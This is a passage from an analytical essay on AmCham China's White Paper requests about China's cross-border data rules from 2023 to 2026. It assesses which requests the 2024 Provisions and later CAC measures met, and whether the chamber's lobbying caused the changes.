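The 2024 White Paper appeared about a month after the Provisions. In its summary of that edition, AmCham China described the lighter approach it wanted "as encouraged by the recent regulations", so it was asking officials to follow through on a change it welcomed. The high Scorecard rating for banking is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because AmCham China's release credited two sectors with high progress in "cross-border data flows and ESG investing" without specifying which sector made progress on which.

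In its 2023 chapter, AmCham China asked China to stop requiring companies to keep data in the country. By 2025 its requests were more practical. It wanted sandbox trials, clearer procedures, a clearer scope for sensitive data, and pilot programs to test ways of moving data across borders and give companies time to adapt. Companies praised Shanghai's data pilot zones but wanted central and local officials to coordinate enforcement better.

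According to Xu's report for Caixin, the chamber's 2026 White Paper said that the 2024 Provisions and the negative-list trials had eased some compliance burdens, and it asked for clearer operational guidelines. The chamber was still uneasy about the concepts behind the rules. Chen (2026), in *Beijing's emphasis on security weighing on US firms' optimism*, quotes the White Paper as describing data security definitions as "broad and evolving".

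There is little survey evidence on whether members share this view. The chamber's public summaries of these three editions cite its annual business survey on subjects such as profits and US-China tensions, but include no figure on data rules. The closest result is from 2025, when members were divided on the regulatory environment as a whole. The summary omits the sample size and the wording of the question, and the answers could reflect views on anything from procurement to data.

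### Which requests China met

China has largely granted the request on staff records. It also granted the insurance request by basing its test on the number of people whose data a company exports instead of the size of the company's business. The notice rule and the industry lists partly meet the request for a clear definition of important data, but China has not excluded commercial data.

The CAC still uses volume as a measure of risk, with a higher threshold for non-sensitive data. The Provisions do not exempt business contact details, but a company can now send up to 100,000 people's details without formality, which solves the problem for many companies. The Provisions also do not mention the APEC privacy rules. China has instead developed its own certification system, under measures that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026). The CAC says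 a certified multinational group will be able to move personal information internally without a separate contract for each country's subsidiary. That would give companies some of the convenience of the APEC system, but under Chinese standards.

The CAC has published several rounds of answers to companies' questions, including the set of 31 October 2025 that Mok translated in *Q&A on Policies for Administration of the Security of Overseas Data Transfers* (2025). The chamber evidently wanted more, since it repeated its request for clearer guidance six months later.

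The chamber may have contributed to these changes, but the dates alone do not show that it did. The CAC published its draft of the Provisions on 28 September 2023, five months after the White Paper. By then Beijing had its own reasons to act. Foreign investment was weak in 2023, and WilmerHale (2024) links the final text to the State Council's wider program of 24 measures for foreign investors. The final version came out on the eve of the China Development Forum, where Chinese leaders meet foreign executives. Geopolitechs covered it under the title *China presented a gift to foreign executives by loosening data export rules* (2024).

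The 2026 White Paper, published on 23 April, recommended a negative list for Shanghai, which already had one. Shanghai issued a new version the next day, but the timing was a coincidence, since officials must have started work on it long before.
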